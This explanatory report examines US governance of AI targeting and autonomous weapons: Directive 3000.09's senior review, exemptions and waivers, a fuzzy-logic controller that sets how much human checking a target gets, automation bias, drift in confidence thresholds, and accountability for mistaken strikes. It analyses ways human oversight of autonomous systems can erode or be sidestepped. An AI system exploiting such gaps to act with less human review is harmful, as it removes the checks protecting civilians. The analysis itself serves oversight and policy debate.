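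The effects of small changes to several settings also multiply. Suppose a swarm of attack drones searches 50 square kilometres for two hours, and one civilian truck that resembles a launcher passes through each square kilometre every hour. The drones see 100 such trucks. If the software mistakes 0.2% of them for launchers, the commander should expect 0.2 wrong strikes. Doubling both the area and the time raises this to 0.8. If the commander then lowers the threshold so that the software mistakes 2% of the trucks, and the swarm carries enough weapons, the expected number rises to 8, forty times the original figure for the same mission.

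U.S. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires testing to give enough confidence that a weapon will complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intended and that, if it can't, it will stop or get more input from an operator. A drone that has lost its communications link can't get that input, so it must stop.

Communication problems affect people too. An article from the Marine Corps Association (2025) says the Marines' way of delegating authority takes too long and relies too much on communications. Commanders could respond by delegating more in advance, to junior officers or to machines. One advantage of choosing officers is that they may recognise a situation nobody planned for.

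Software can influence who decides on a strike. The Pentagon has partly automated its estimates of civilian harm. If a program estimates 12 casualties when the right number is 40, a strike that should have gone to the defence secretary under the 2005 rules stays with a general. A Pentagon spokesman told Defense Daily that it was generally impractical to measure how well one such tool reduces civilian casualties. Larry Lewis, who had studied civilian casualties for the Joint Staff, disagreed and said the measurement was necessary because predicted and actual harm differ. Lewis has the better argument, at least for strikes that investigators can examine afterwards.

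### The West Point proposal

A commander could also let software decide how much checking each target needs. *Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence*, an Army War College paper by Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff, describes a controller that would do this. The paper concerns a large war with thousands of targets a day, in which analysts would soon fall behind if they had to re-inspect every detection.

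The controller uses the software's confidence in a detection and the commander's tolerance for risk, each a number from 0 to 100. The commander sets the risk tolerance with a dial, and might turn it down in a crowded city and up when the enemy is about to overrun friendly troops.

The controller then applies *fuzzy logic*, in which a number can belong partly to two categories. In the paper's example, a risk tolerance of 33 counts as half low and half moderate, and a confidence of 66 as half moderate and half high. This activates four rules, one for each combination, and each has a weight of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Every rule has an output of 1 for maximum human involvement, 0.5 for moderate or 0 for minimum. Lowrance and colleagues assign 1 when both inputs are low, 0.5 when both are moderate and 0 when both are high. The other values here are illustrative:

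| | Low risk tolerance | Moderate risk tolerance | High risk tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Moderate confidence | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| High confidence | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The example activates the four cells at the lower left, whose average is 0.5. An average below 0.25 leads to minimum involvement, one above 0.75 to maximum, and anything else to moderate, so this target gets moderate involvement. If the commander turns the dial from 33 to 66, the four cells at the lower right apply instead. Their average is 0.125, so the target in the same image now gets minimum involvement.

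With maximum human involvement, a person verifies every step. With minimum involvement, the software detects the target, chooses a weapon and checks for civilians and friendly forces before anyone has to review its work. Moderate involvement works the same way, except that a person must inspect any detection or risk assessment that falls short of a strict threshold. In all three cases, an officer makes the final decision to fire. Lowrance and colleagues want several officers, at different headquarters, to hold that authority so that targets do not pile up at the last step.

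The dial would force commanders to state how much risk they accept, and a log of its settings would be useful evidence after a mistake. The design follows the rule that more risk calls for more human attention. But it adds checks at the same level of command, whereas the Iraq rules moved the decision to someone less involved in the battle. A higher headquarters could partly make up for this by limiting how far a commander may turn the dial.

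Relying on the software's confidence is riskier. If a network confidently misjudges scenes unlike its training images, the controller will remove human checks when they are most needed.

The dial also combines two kinds of risk. A platoon about to be overrun beside a village has good reason to accept a greater chance of wasting shells on an empty field, but not necessarily a greater chance of hitting the village. The paper suggests giving the controller expected civilian harm as a separate input, but leaves this out of its worked example.

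Requiring a person to give final authorisation helps less than it seems to. With minimum human involvement, the authorising officer receives a complete file that nobody else has checked, and experiments on automation bias give little reason to expect the officer to find its errors. The paper presents a design and recommends experiments, so there is no evidence yet on how officers would perform.

This could get worse if the controller learned how much checking to require from how often people correct its past decisions, which has been suggested for future work. If tired officers stopped correcting it, the controller would learn to require less checking.

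### What a combatant commander may not change

Combatant commanders can always set stricter limits than a weapon's approval requires, but they have much less freedom to loosen the approved limits. The U.S. Department of Defense requires commanders to get specific approval from the senior-review officials before using or modifying a weapon in a way that falls outside the exempt categories.

For example, a supervised gun that defends a base against missiles and drones is exempt from the approval requirement. The exemption covers only supervised use against objects, so a commander needs approval to use the gun against people or to run it without a supervisor.

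An approved autonomous weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ "substantially" from those the officials considered. Moving a recognition system from Afghanistan to the Philippines, where Maven did much worse, would presumably count, while moving it to the next valley would not. The directive sets no numerical threshold for a substantial difference.

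### Delegation without a decision

Authority can also pass to machines or junior officers without anyone at the top deciding that it should, for example when approvals are hurried. In 2003 the United States launched 50 air strikes at Iraqi leaders and killed none of the intended targets. Human Rights Watch investigated four of those strikes, which killed 42 civilians. American forces had located some leaders by tracking their satellite phones, a method accurate only to within 100 metres, which left an area of about 31,400 square metres. A Defense Department source said that Central Command had not adequately estimated civilian harm for all the leadership strikes because it thought there was no time. The rule about 30 civilians remained in force, but it could not work properly without those estimates.

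Officers can also loosen the rules in steps too small to attract much attention. Military Times' *New rules allow more civilian casualties in air war against ISIS* (2016) describes one such change. Ten days after the Mosul strike in March 2017, Lieutenant General Stephen Townsend, the coalition commander, acknowledged "some relatively minor adjustments" that had partly decentralised the approval of fire missions, according to The Cipher Brief. Townsend said they were not really related to the reported rise in civilian deaths. The timing shows that a change in who approves strikes can become public only after people start asking about civilian deaths, though it doesn't by itself prove Townsend wrong.

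With software, the steps can be even smaller. A watch officer facing a backlog might lower a confidence threshold from 0.9 to 0.8 for one night, and the next shift might leave it there. Or an update might raise the software's confidence scores, so that more detections pass the same threshold. Suppose each monthly update lets 5% more targets skip a human check, and nobody considers 5% substantial. After a year, 80% more targets skip the check, although no commander has changed a setting.

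The Pentagon's directive covers only weapon systems, so it would not necessarily apply to machines that do the work leading up to a shot. DiNapoli describes three systems that the Army tested together in 2020. TITAN combined data from many sensors, Prometheus recognised threats in the data and produced their coordinates, and FIRESTORM matched the threats with weapons. Together they covered most of the work before a shot, but none was a weapon system.

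A headquarters could detect the drift by recording the share of targets that a person checked before final approval. If that share fell from 60% to 20% in a month with no change in orders, a senior officer would have good reason to find out why.

### Who answers for a mistaken strike

DiNapoli imagines a commander who sends a drone into a small area to kill a man aged 30 to 40 in a blue hat. The drone kills the wrong person, a civilian. In one version, it mistakes the civilian's yellow hat for a blue one.

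Some further invented facts make the case harder to judge. A recent update caused the software to confuse the two colours at dusk. The developer recorded the problem in its test notes, but the commander's staff filed the notes without reading them. A sergeant watching the video had four seconds to stop the attack but did not.

Under the doctrine of command responsibility in international criminal law, commanders are responsible for their subordinates' war crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. The doctrine does not fit the strike well, because the drone cannot intend anything and so cannot commit a crime, and the sergeant's slowness was probably not a crime either. The commander could be directly liable for ordering an unlawful attack, but an honest mistake is not normally a war crime. Some courts have accepted recklessness,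 while the International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge. A prosecutor would have a much better case if the commander had read the test notes and launched at dusk anyway.

**The responsibility gap.** The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that nobody could fairly be blamed for the deaths some autonomous weapons cause. In his view, the programmers may have disclosed that the machine could err, and they cannot predict what it will do once it has learned from experience. The commander does not control its choices, and punishing the machine is meaningless because it cannot suffer. He held that a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death, and concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

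In the yellow-hat strike, the staff ignored a warning, so the case does not show a gap of this kind. Suppose no test had revealed the problem. The commander would still have known that the software sometimes makes mistakes, as a gunner knows that some shells go astray, and would have chosen to accept that risk. That is a good reason to hold the commander responsible if somebody has measured the error rate in similar conditions. If nobody has, the commander may be at fault for using the weapon at all.

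Sparrow's argument is stronger for machines whose behaviour nobody can usefully predict. Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026) warn in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* that AI agents which set their own goals may behave in ways that nobody programmed or can readily explain. An error rate from earlier tests would be little help in predicting how such a system will behave.

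Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies automation, uses the term "moral crumple zone" for the tendency to blame a system's operator when the system fails. Just as the front of a car crumples to protect the passengers, the operator absorbs blame that might otherwise reach the designers.

DiNapoli gives the example of the destroyer USS John S. McCain, which collided with a tanker near Singapore in August 2017, killing ten sailors. The Navy blamed the crew in its investigation and charged the captain with homicide, though he eventually pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty. But the National Transportation Safety Board found that the design of the ship's new touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely. In the mode the crew was using, a sailor at one station could take control of the steering from another station without the agreement of the sailor there. According to a news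 investigation that DiNapoli cites, nobody responsible for developing or deploying the system faced any known consequences.

In the yellow-hat strike, the sergeant is in the crumple zone. The log shows that the sergeant had a stop button and did not press it, and this is easier to establish than why the staff ignored a document. Blaming the sergeant would be unfair, because four seconds was too little time to question the software. It would also leave the fault in place for the next crew.

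The Pentagon's reply to such worries is that whoever authorises the use of AI stays responsible. Its ethical principles require personnel to exercise judgement and care "while remaining responsible" for developing, deploying and using AI. In the example, the commander chose the drone, the area and the hour, and could have asked whether the drone worked at dusk.

This gives one person a strong reason to ask before launching, which neither the responsibility gap nor the crumple zone does. But it can also make the commander the crumple zone instead of someone a few ranks lower. If the commander asked and received a false assurance, or if superiors had demanded so many strikes that there was no time to ask, punishing the commander alone would protect the people who caused the problem.

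DiNapoli spreads responsibility according to what went wrong:

| What the inquiry finds | Who may be responsible |
|---|---|
| Several men in the area fitted the description | The commander and the intelligence staff |
| The intended target was not wearing a hat | The commander and the intelligence staff |
| The software took yellow for blue | The designers and testers |
| The drone could never tell the colours apart, and the commander did not know | Those who trained the operators |

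DiNapoli argues that accountability follows naturally if people had meaningful control at each stage, but in practice it follows less naturally. In the yellow-hat strike, the developer released a faulty update, the staff filed the warning, the commander did not ask and the sergeant had too little time. Each contributed, but perhaps nobody did enough wrong to be convicted. An army can still dismiss an officer or withdraw an update without a criminal case, provided it knows what happened, which DiNapoli notes depends on records. Those records would need to include the software version, the threshold, the area and who last changed each of them.

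The dead man's family should not have to wait for that inquiry. A government can compensate them without first deciding which of its people was at fault. The Pentagon has authorised $3 million a year for voluntary payments to victims of its operations, but Defense Daily reports that in one year it paid none of it.

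## Who approves an autonomous weapon in the Pentagon

A commander can let a drone choose its own targets only if officials in Washington have already approved that type of drone to do so. Under Directive 3000.09, unless an autonomous weapon qualifies for an exemption, three senior officials must approve it before formal development, and three must approve it before troops use it. A weapon whose operator selects the targets needs neither approval, which gives developers a reason to leave target selection to an operator.

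### The senior review

Under the procedure the U.S. Department of Defense adopted in 2023, four officials share responsibility for approving autonomous weapons, and two of them sign at both stages.

| Official | Main concern | Signs before development | Signs before fielding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under secretary for policy | Strategy, allies, the rules on autonomy | Yes | Yes |
| Vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | What the armed forces need in combat | Yes | Yes |
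| Under secretary for research and engineering | Technology and early testing | Yes | No |
| Under secretary for acquisition and sustainment | Buying and maintaining weapons | No | Yes |

All three officials at each stage have to approve, so any one of them can block a weapon. A working group supports them and, when asked, advises the armed services on whether a planned weapon needs the review. Its members include lawyers, testers, AI specialists and military planners.

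Formal development starts only after engineers have settled a preliminary design. Michael Horowitz, who then ran the Pentagon office responsible for the policy, told Breaking Defense that the directive does not cover the science and technology phase, which includes laboratory work and field experiments. A team therefore needs none of these signatures to build and try out a drone that hunts for targets. Fielding includes any operational use, even of a prototype, so a unit that takes such an experimental drone into combat needs the second approval, whether or not the Pentagon has decided to buy more.

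The officials verify seven points at each stage. They look mainly at designs and plans before development, and at the results of testing and training before fielding.

| Subject | Before development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design allows appropriate levels of it | Demonstrations show that the equipment, training and doctrine allow it |
| Failures | The design makes them less likely and less harmful | Safeguards are in place, and someone monitors changes in surroundings, data and use |
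| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests have covered realistic conditions and possible enemy action, and engineers can correct the software quickly |
| AI | Plans exist to follow the Pentagon's AI principles | Deployment and use will follow them |
| Law | Lawyers have finished a preliminary review | Lawyers have finished a full review |

Before fielding, the officials also check the training and the controls. Before development, they check that the design keeps attacks within the time and area the commander intends and accounts for risks to anyone or anything that is not a target. The fielding list does not include these two design checks, even though officials could then examine the finished weapon. The required tests should address many of the same issues, because they have to reflect the possible consequences of an unintended attack.

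Neither list contains a maximum error rate. The directive's glossary defines minimising failures as reducing them to "acceptable levels", which leaves the officials to decide what is acceptable. The imaginary drone swarm in the previous section would wrongly strike 0.2 trucks per mission on average, or 20 trucks in 100 missions. Testers can supply that number, but the officials must judge whether destroying the enemy's launchers is worth hitting 20 civilian trucks.

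### Why approval sits so high

When the Pentagon first issued the directive in 2012, its stated purpose was to reduce failures that could lead to unintended engagements, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The directive does not explain why such senior people must sign, but that purpose suggests two likely reasons. A faulty update can cause every drone that receives it to mistake a bus for a launcher on the same day, which would spread the error much further than one soldier's mistake. A wrong strike near a border could also draw another country into the conflict, and a battalion commander is badly placed to weigh that risk.

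The choice of offices matters as well as their rank. A service that has spent years developing a drone will want to use it. The under secretary for policy has less invested in the drone and more reason to consider how allies would react if it hit the wrong target.

The 2012 version of the directive listed 11 requirements and needed signatures from two under secretaries and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, the country's highest-ranking officer. While it was in force, Gregory Allen of CSIS warned that approval, already very hard to obtain, could become impossible if every retraining of a recognition model restarted the process. He suggested that officials approve the method of retraining and testing in advance and specify which new features would need another review. The 2023 version replaced the chairman with the vice chairman and requires a new review only for substantial changes, but it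 does not specify whether retraining counts as one.

### Which weapons are exempt

Four kinds of weapon can skip the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend staffed bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks;
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend drones and other uncrewed vehicles on operations;
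- autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to objects, as a jammer might.

Both exemptions for supervised weapons cover only weapons that target objects, which the directive calls materiel. The directive does not cover cyber capabilities, mines or unarmed platforms. An exempt weapon still goes through ordinary testing and legal review, and the directive calls for a written record of why it is exempt.

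The 2023 revision widened these exemptions by adding the defence of uncrewed vehicles. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, gave Breaking Defense an example of how far this could stretch. A robot dog carrying supplies could have an automatic cannon to protect itself. If it came near enemy tanks, it could fire at them as "materiel", although tanks usually have people inside. The same question arises in air defence, where the target may also be an object with people inside. In 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado with a crew of two.

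The revision also exempted networked defences, in which the gun and its supervisor are in different places. Breaking Defense interpreted this as letting a gun keep firing after the network fails and nobody can see what it is doing. That reading is possible because the directive defines a supervised weapon by what its designers intended, not by whether the link is working. The weapon must still stop when an attack cannot go as the commander intended, so a careful designer would make the gun stop when the link fails, but the directive does not explicitly require this.

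### Three systems under the directive

In the Pentagon's view, recognition software that marks vehicles in drone video for an analyst falls outside the directive if it runs on a server and controls no weapon. If a company installs the same software on an attack drone, where it draws boxes around vehicles and the operator chooses one, the drone becomes a semi-autonomous weapon. The directive applies to the drone, but the senior review does not.

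The supervised base-defence gun from the previous section selects its own targets, but it is also exempt from the senior review as long as it fires only at objects, not people, and is defending against sudden or massed attacks.

Finally, suppose an army wants a drone that flies 200 kilometres, searches a stretch of road for fuel tankers and attacks any it finds. No operator has selected a particular tanker, and the drone isn't defending anything, so no exemption applies. The three officials would have to approve it before formal development. Their questions would include how the drone stays within its stretch of road, what it does if it finds no tanker and how it avoids attacking civilian tankers. Years later, three officials would examine the test results before any unit could use it.

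The army could avoid all of this by having the drone send a picture back and wait for an operator to choose a tanker. The drone would then be semi-autonomous, even if nothing else about it changed.

### What keeping an operator is worth

This difference gives developers a reason to leave the choice of target to a person, which is probably one of the directive's most useful effects. But the weapon stays exempt as long as an operator makes the selection, whether that person examines each target or approves everything. If the software proposes 300 vehicles an hour, an operator who must answer every proposal has 12 seconds for each. A tester could object to such an arrangement because the directive requires controls that support informed decisions, but the three senior officials would not review it.

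A drone with both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes still needs the review if the Pentagon *intends* it to operate in the autonomous one. A drone like Anduril's Altius could therefore apparently count as semi-autonomous even though its software can, according to Just Security, carry out a whole mission by itself. Switching that ability on in wartime might take minutes, but the previously exempt drone would then need approval, and a commander in a hurry might seek a waiver.

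### The deputy secretary's waiver

The deputy secretary of defense, the Pentagon's second-highest civilian, can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". Any of the four officials who conduct the reviews can request a waiver. The directive does not define urgency or limit how long a waiver lasts. The waiver covers only the senior review, so the duties to test the weapon, review its legality and allow for human judgment still apply.

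*Notification of waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, a provision Congress included in the defence act for fiscal year 2026, requires the defence secretary to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of issuing a waiver. The notice must describe the weapon, give the reason for the waiver and estimate how long it will last. The notice must be unclassified but can have a classified annex. The provision also adds legal reviews to the reports that Congress already receives on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

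Notification does not give Congress a veto. A drone could be used in combat for almost a month before the committees learned of the waiver, and some wars reach their worst fighting sooner than that. The requirement is still valuable because it makes the deputy secretary have a reason for the waiver and put it in writing.

### Is targeting software a weapon?

The dispute over software matters because the review applies only to what counts as a weapon system. Officials say AI does not decide what to shoot at, but Katrina Manson told Texas Public Radio (2026) that Maven can even suggest the order in which to strike targets.

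Bondar and Mande of CSIS argue that the directive's logic already applies to such software, because its definition of an autonomous weapon depends on who selects and engages targets and does not mention physical form. They would therefore extend the definition to any agent, "whether embodied in a munition or running as the software that commands one", that can select and engage targets without an operator. They also point out that the White House's June 2026 order requires AI systems themselves to be controllable, as well as the munitions they direct.

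General Christopher Donahue, a former commander of the 18th Airborne Corps, supposedly told Manson that Maven is a weapon system. The remark is unconfirmed, and it would not settle whether Maven formally counts as one, since soldiers often use the term loosely. The directive relies on the Pentagon's dictionary, which defines a weapon system as weapons together with the related equipment needed to use them. A lawyer could argue from this definition either that Maven becomes part of a weapon system once it sends orders to a launcher, or that it remains a planning tool shared by many weapons.

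Reclassifying Maven would at first change less than either side tends to suggest. As long as people select the targets, Maven and the weapons it directs would together be semi-autonomous and so exempt from the senior review. But Maven would have to meet the directive's other rules, on realistic testing, understandable displays and training in the software's limits, each of which looks worth having after Minab. The senior review would be required only if someone let Maven start strikes without an operator selecting the targets, which the April 2026 targeting doctrine treats as a future possibility.

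Bondar and Mande also describe their proposal more broadly, as covering any software agent whose actions can lead to a kill. That would be too broad, because a program that schedules tanker aircraft can contribute to a strike without choosing a target. Reviewing every such program would leave too little time to review the few that do choose targets.

Just Security notes that the current categories do not clearly cover AI agents that carry out multi-step plans, and that autonomy may come to lie in a network of connected systems more than in any one weapon. If one agent ranks targets, a second assigns drones and a third sends the launch order, perhaps none of them counts as a weapon by itself, as with the three programs the Army tested together in 2020. A reviewer would need to assess the whole chain.

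In March 2026 the deputy secretary, Steve Feinberg, made Maven a formal program of record, which gives it a lasting place in the Pentagon's plans and budgets. The power to waive the senior review also belongs to his office.

### What is known about past reviews

In March 2019, more than six years after the directive first appeared, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet needed the senior review. Allen wrote in 2022 that no part of the department had tried to get a weapon through the review, and that this was perhaps the strongest proof of how rigorous the process was.

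The review procedure may also have gone unused because the exemptions covered almost everything the armed forces wanted, since Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot all defend bases or ships. Breaking Defense noted that officials could also have granted waivers. Some developers may not have known how to apply. Paul Scharre, the former Pentagon official, said the old directive required a review without explaining whom to ask, and at least one army colonel working on counter-drone weapons thought autonomous ones were forbidden. Without any completed reviews, there is no way to judge how well the procedure would work.

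The Pentagon became less open about its reviews of autonomous weapons after the 2023 revision. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* reports that officials repeatedly declined that year to discuss the process for any particular weapon. One senior expert said that "we have started that process" but that the details were classified. This suggests at least one weapon had entered review by August 2023, though the expert may have meant only that the new working group was meeting.

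Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the Pentagon has approved no offensive autonomous weapons or several. According to Just Security, there was no known report that US forces had deployed one, and no known direct official statement that they had not. It mentions Project Whiplash, an effort to build armed autonomous jet skis, as something that could eventually qualify. The Pentagon could publish the number of reviews, approvals, refusals and waivers each year without naming any weapon. Those figures would show the public whether the senior officials ever refuse approval, and would reveal little to an enemy.

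Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks of autonomous weapons. Mary Wareham, who helped found the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, told Breaking Defense that the directive makes it easier for the United States to develop them. She is right that it bans nothing, as Horowitz also said. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association thought the clearer 2023 procedure would give project managers a green light. But a clear procedure also reduces the risk of fielding such a weapon by accident and makes it easier to establish afterwards who approved it.

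### The order to rewrite the directive

NSPM-11, the memorandum on AI in national security that President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, gave the defence secretary 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required a review every year afterwards. The previous update came more than ten years after the directive was first issued.

The memorandum does not specify whether the senior review should become stricter or looser. It calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and also for rigorous testing and AI that people can monitor and correct. A future directive could satisfy both demands by setting deadlines for the reviewers. It could also drop one of the two reviews and describe the other as sufficient.

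Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, worried about the second outcome. In a letter to Hegseth a week after the order, Gallego (2026) asked how a rushed revision would protect American troops from their own weapons. He also raised the danger, which gets little attention in the debate, that an adversary might trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing civilians in an allied country, in the hope that the ally would close its bases to US forces. Horowitz was less worried and told NOTUS that he trusted the military to put reliability first in the weapons it deploys. Commanders have good reason to avoid weapons that might kill their own soldiers, but less reason to avoid errors that harm people far away.

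The 90 days ended on 3 September. By early December 2026 the Pentagon did not appear to have published a revision, so the 2023 version remains the latest public one. The department may have finished the new text without releasing it, as happened with the targeting doctrine. Congress's rule about waivers would still apply, because it also covers any successor directive. The Pentagon can rewrite the list of approving officials and the exemptions, however, because they are its own policy.

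### Did a January memo drop human judgment?

Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* states that an AI strategy memo of 9 January 2026, months before the June order, "apparently removed" the main safeguard, the requirement for appropriate levels of human judgment.

The claim is probably wrong, because the requirement is in Directive 3000.09, which the White House ordered the Pentagon to update in June, and Gallego's letter that month described the directive as the core policy then in force. Defense One (2026) reports that the memo's section on "responsible AI" rejects models with ideological "tuning" and requires AI contracts to permit "any lawful use". That requirement limits what a supplier can forbid but does not release commanders from the Pentagon's own rules. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* more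 cautiously describes the memo as implying that the department would reassess earlier restraints.

The memo also created a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any non-statutory requirement that slows the delivery of AI, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. The senior review is a non-statutory requirement, so a literal reading of the board's power could include it, although the directive reserves waivers for the deputy secretary. Congress must be told about waivers "under" Directive 3000.09, but a lawyer could argue that a waiver from the board does not count as one. There is no public sign that the board has waived the review, but the revised directive could close this gap in one sentence.

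### Too few people to check the AI

Senior officials depend on staff to tell them whether an AI system is ready. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported that the Pentagon's "responsible AI" division had filled only three of its ten posts as of February. Military Times adds that 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's responsible-AI plan were unfinished in April. A council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

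These gaps matter for the senior review because the three officials must verify, before a weapon is fielded, that its AI is consistent with the same plan, and almost half of the plan's tasks are incomplete.

The GAO also surveyed officials from ten of the department's more than 300 AI projects, one from each. The projects included tools that identify targets automatically. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four officials said their project's requirements did not align with the guidelines, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. Ten projects are too few to represent 300, and some were at an early stage. But if any of the three projects with uncertain monitoring is an autonomous weapon, it cannot properly pass the second review until monitoring is in place.

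The Pentagon agreed with the GAO's recommendations to address the division's staffing needs and give the council a charter. But officials had told the auditors that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a reorganisation. Under the directive, the department's AI office is supposed to evaluate AI in autonomous weapons and advise the defence secretary. The reorganisation moved that office under Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who has said that "speed defines victory in the AI era" and who also signs the first of the two reviews.

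### Faster approval for counter-drone weapons

Many counter-drone guns are exempt from the senior review because they operate under a person's supervision and defend bases against objects. They still need ordinary safety and legal reviews, which Hegseth's memorandum of 28 September 2026 shortened. ExecutiveGov reports that lawyers should finish their review within 10 days of receiving the necessary information. A service may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. Officials will issue interim approvals when tests suggest low or manageable risk.

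There is a good case for this. In *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026), a spokesperson for the Pentagon's counter-drone task force argues that administrative delay is itself a risk, as it is for a base under attack. If the Navy has tested a jammer properly, the Army gains little by testing it again for the same job. But it is hard to decide what counts as the same job, because a gun that proved safe at a desert outpost may be dangerous at a base beside a civilian airport.

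The memo also changes the incentives of the people who review these weapons. Under a corrected copy dated 5 November, officials must record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force, according to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026). Anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation. Public accounts of the memo mention no equivalent for someone who approves a weapon that later hits an airliner. A reviewer with doubts can therefore easily avoid trouble by approving. Requiring a signed reason for approvals as well would take a few minutes and remove the bias.

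The corrected version also made a less conspicuous change. The first version assigned a deputy general counsel to help coordinate a fielding review. The corrected version removed that line and sends completed legal reviews to the Pentagon's lawyers through the task force's own legal adviser. The Pentagon gave Vincent no explanation. The task force exists to get counter-drone weapons into use, so its lawyer may find it harder to object than a lawyer who works elsewhere.

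### A command for autonomous warfare

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would supply drones and robotic systems to all the armed services under a four-star officer. The last new command of this kind, for space, dates from 2019, according to the Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo of 30 November sets a date of 1 October 2027 for initial operations and a deadline of 7 January for sending the president a choice of commander.

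Greenberg Traurig's *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026) explains that the president can create the command under existing law, but that it may need new legislation for the budget and buying powers Hegseth wants. Congress may not pass that legislation; Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reports that support there is doubtful. The November memo provides for this possibility by stating that the defence secretary can delegate the powers already available.

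CSIS reports that the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, the office that replaced the Replicator drone programme, started in late 2025 with $225 million. Its budget request for fiscal year 2027 was about $54 billion, 240 times as much. If even a small share of that goes to weapons that choose their own targets, the senior officials could receive more requests in one year than in the directive's first six years.

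Nothing announced so far changes who must approve an autonomous weapon. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* reports that planners want to move buying decisions closer to front-line units and to use exercises and combat to decide which systems to expand. This is a sensible way to learn about ordinary drones, since combat would test them hard. But sending a drone that selects its own targets into combat counts as fielding it, so the three officials would have to approve the drone before combat could show whether it works.

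The 2023 directive makes the armed services, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies responsible for submitting weapons to the senior review. It gives other combatant commands duties only in how they use weapons, because they have not normally developed them. The new Autonomous Warfare Command would be a combatant command with some of a service's powers to develop and buy weapons. Its weapons would still need approval, but the directive does not make its commander responsible for requesting it.

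## Presidents, legislatures, companies and treaties

The senior review is the Pentagon's own policy, so a president can order a rewrite of Directive 3000.09, as Donald Trump did in June 2026, and Congress can replace the directive with a statute. Companies can refuse to supply software for a use they consider unsafe. Other governments can press for a treaty, but it wouldn't bind the United States unless the United States joined.

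### What a head of government can decide

The US Constitution makes the president commander-in-chief. Within the limits of statute and the law of war, a president can order forces into action, approve their rules of engagement and tell the defence secretary which weapons may choose their own targets. No general US statute requires a person to approve each strike, so a president who wanted to let machines strike without approval would mainly have to change Pentagon policy. A British prime minister has similar freedom, because the government sends forces to war under the royal prerogative, a power inherited from the Crown, and consults Parliament only by convention.

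A president can authorize the use of AI to choose targets, but that doesn't make the AI reliable, and confidence in it has to come from testing. AP reports that Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, can imagine AI determining which targets to hit, though only once people are confident that it will direct violence where they intend.

### Nuclear weapons

Governments have reserved the decision to use nuclear weapons for people more clearly than any other military decision. In the United States, only the president can order their use. Although a missile can fly between continents in about half an hour, a nuclear power with missile submarines has less need for automation than a ship under missile attack. It can wait for a second radar report because its submarines can survive a first strike and retaliate later. Acting on a false alarm could also kill millions of people,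 and the satellites Petrov was monitoring gave five false warnings in one night.

At a meeting in Lima in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the White House's written account. This was a political statement, with no inspections to verify compliance. Its wording covers only the decision itself, not software that detects launches or ranks the options a president sees.

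US law has moved in the same direction. The defence act for fiscal year 2025 made it national policy that AI should not weaken the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's nuclear decisions. A defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June 2026 would, according to Arms Control Today, prohibit the use of AI or autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Members of both parties had sought such a ban in 2023.

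Senator Kirsten Gillibrand also proposed banning AI from nuclear targeting, but the committee's bill does not include the ban. A president could therefore still have to choose, within minutes, from a list of targets drawn up by software, which is the same problem as with Maven but with far worse consequences.

### The 2026 defence bill

Congress sets military policy mainly through an annual defence authorisation act. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee added rules on autonomous weapons to its version of the act for fiscal year 2027. Most came from a draft by Democrats Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and others from a bill by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam.

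| Text | Main requirements | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coons and Reed's draft | Review before prototyping and before fielding; renewal every three years; bans on AI nuclear-launch decisions and on lethal force without appropriate human judgment | Largely absorbed into the committee's bill |
| Kelly's amendment | "Ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force; the 2023 directive becomes law | Part of the committee's bill |
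| The committee's bill | Supervision, a way to stop the weapon, records of how it selected targets, a register of failures and near misses | Passed the committee 18–9; not law |

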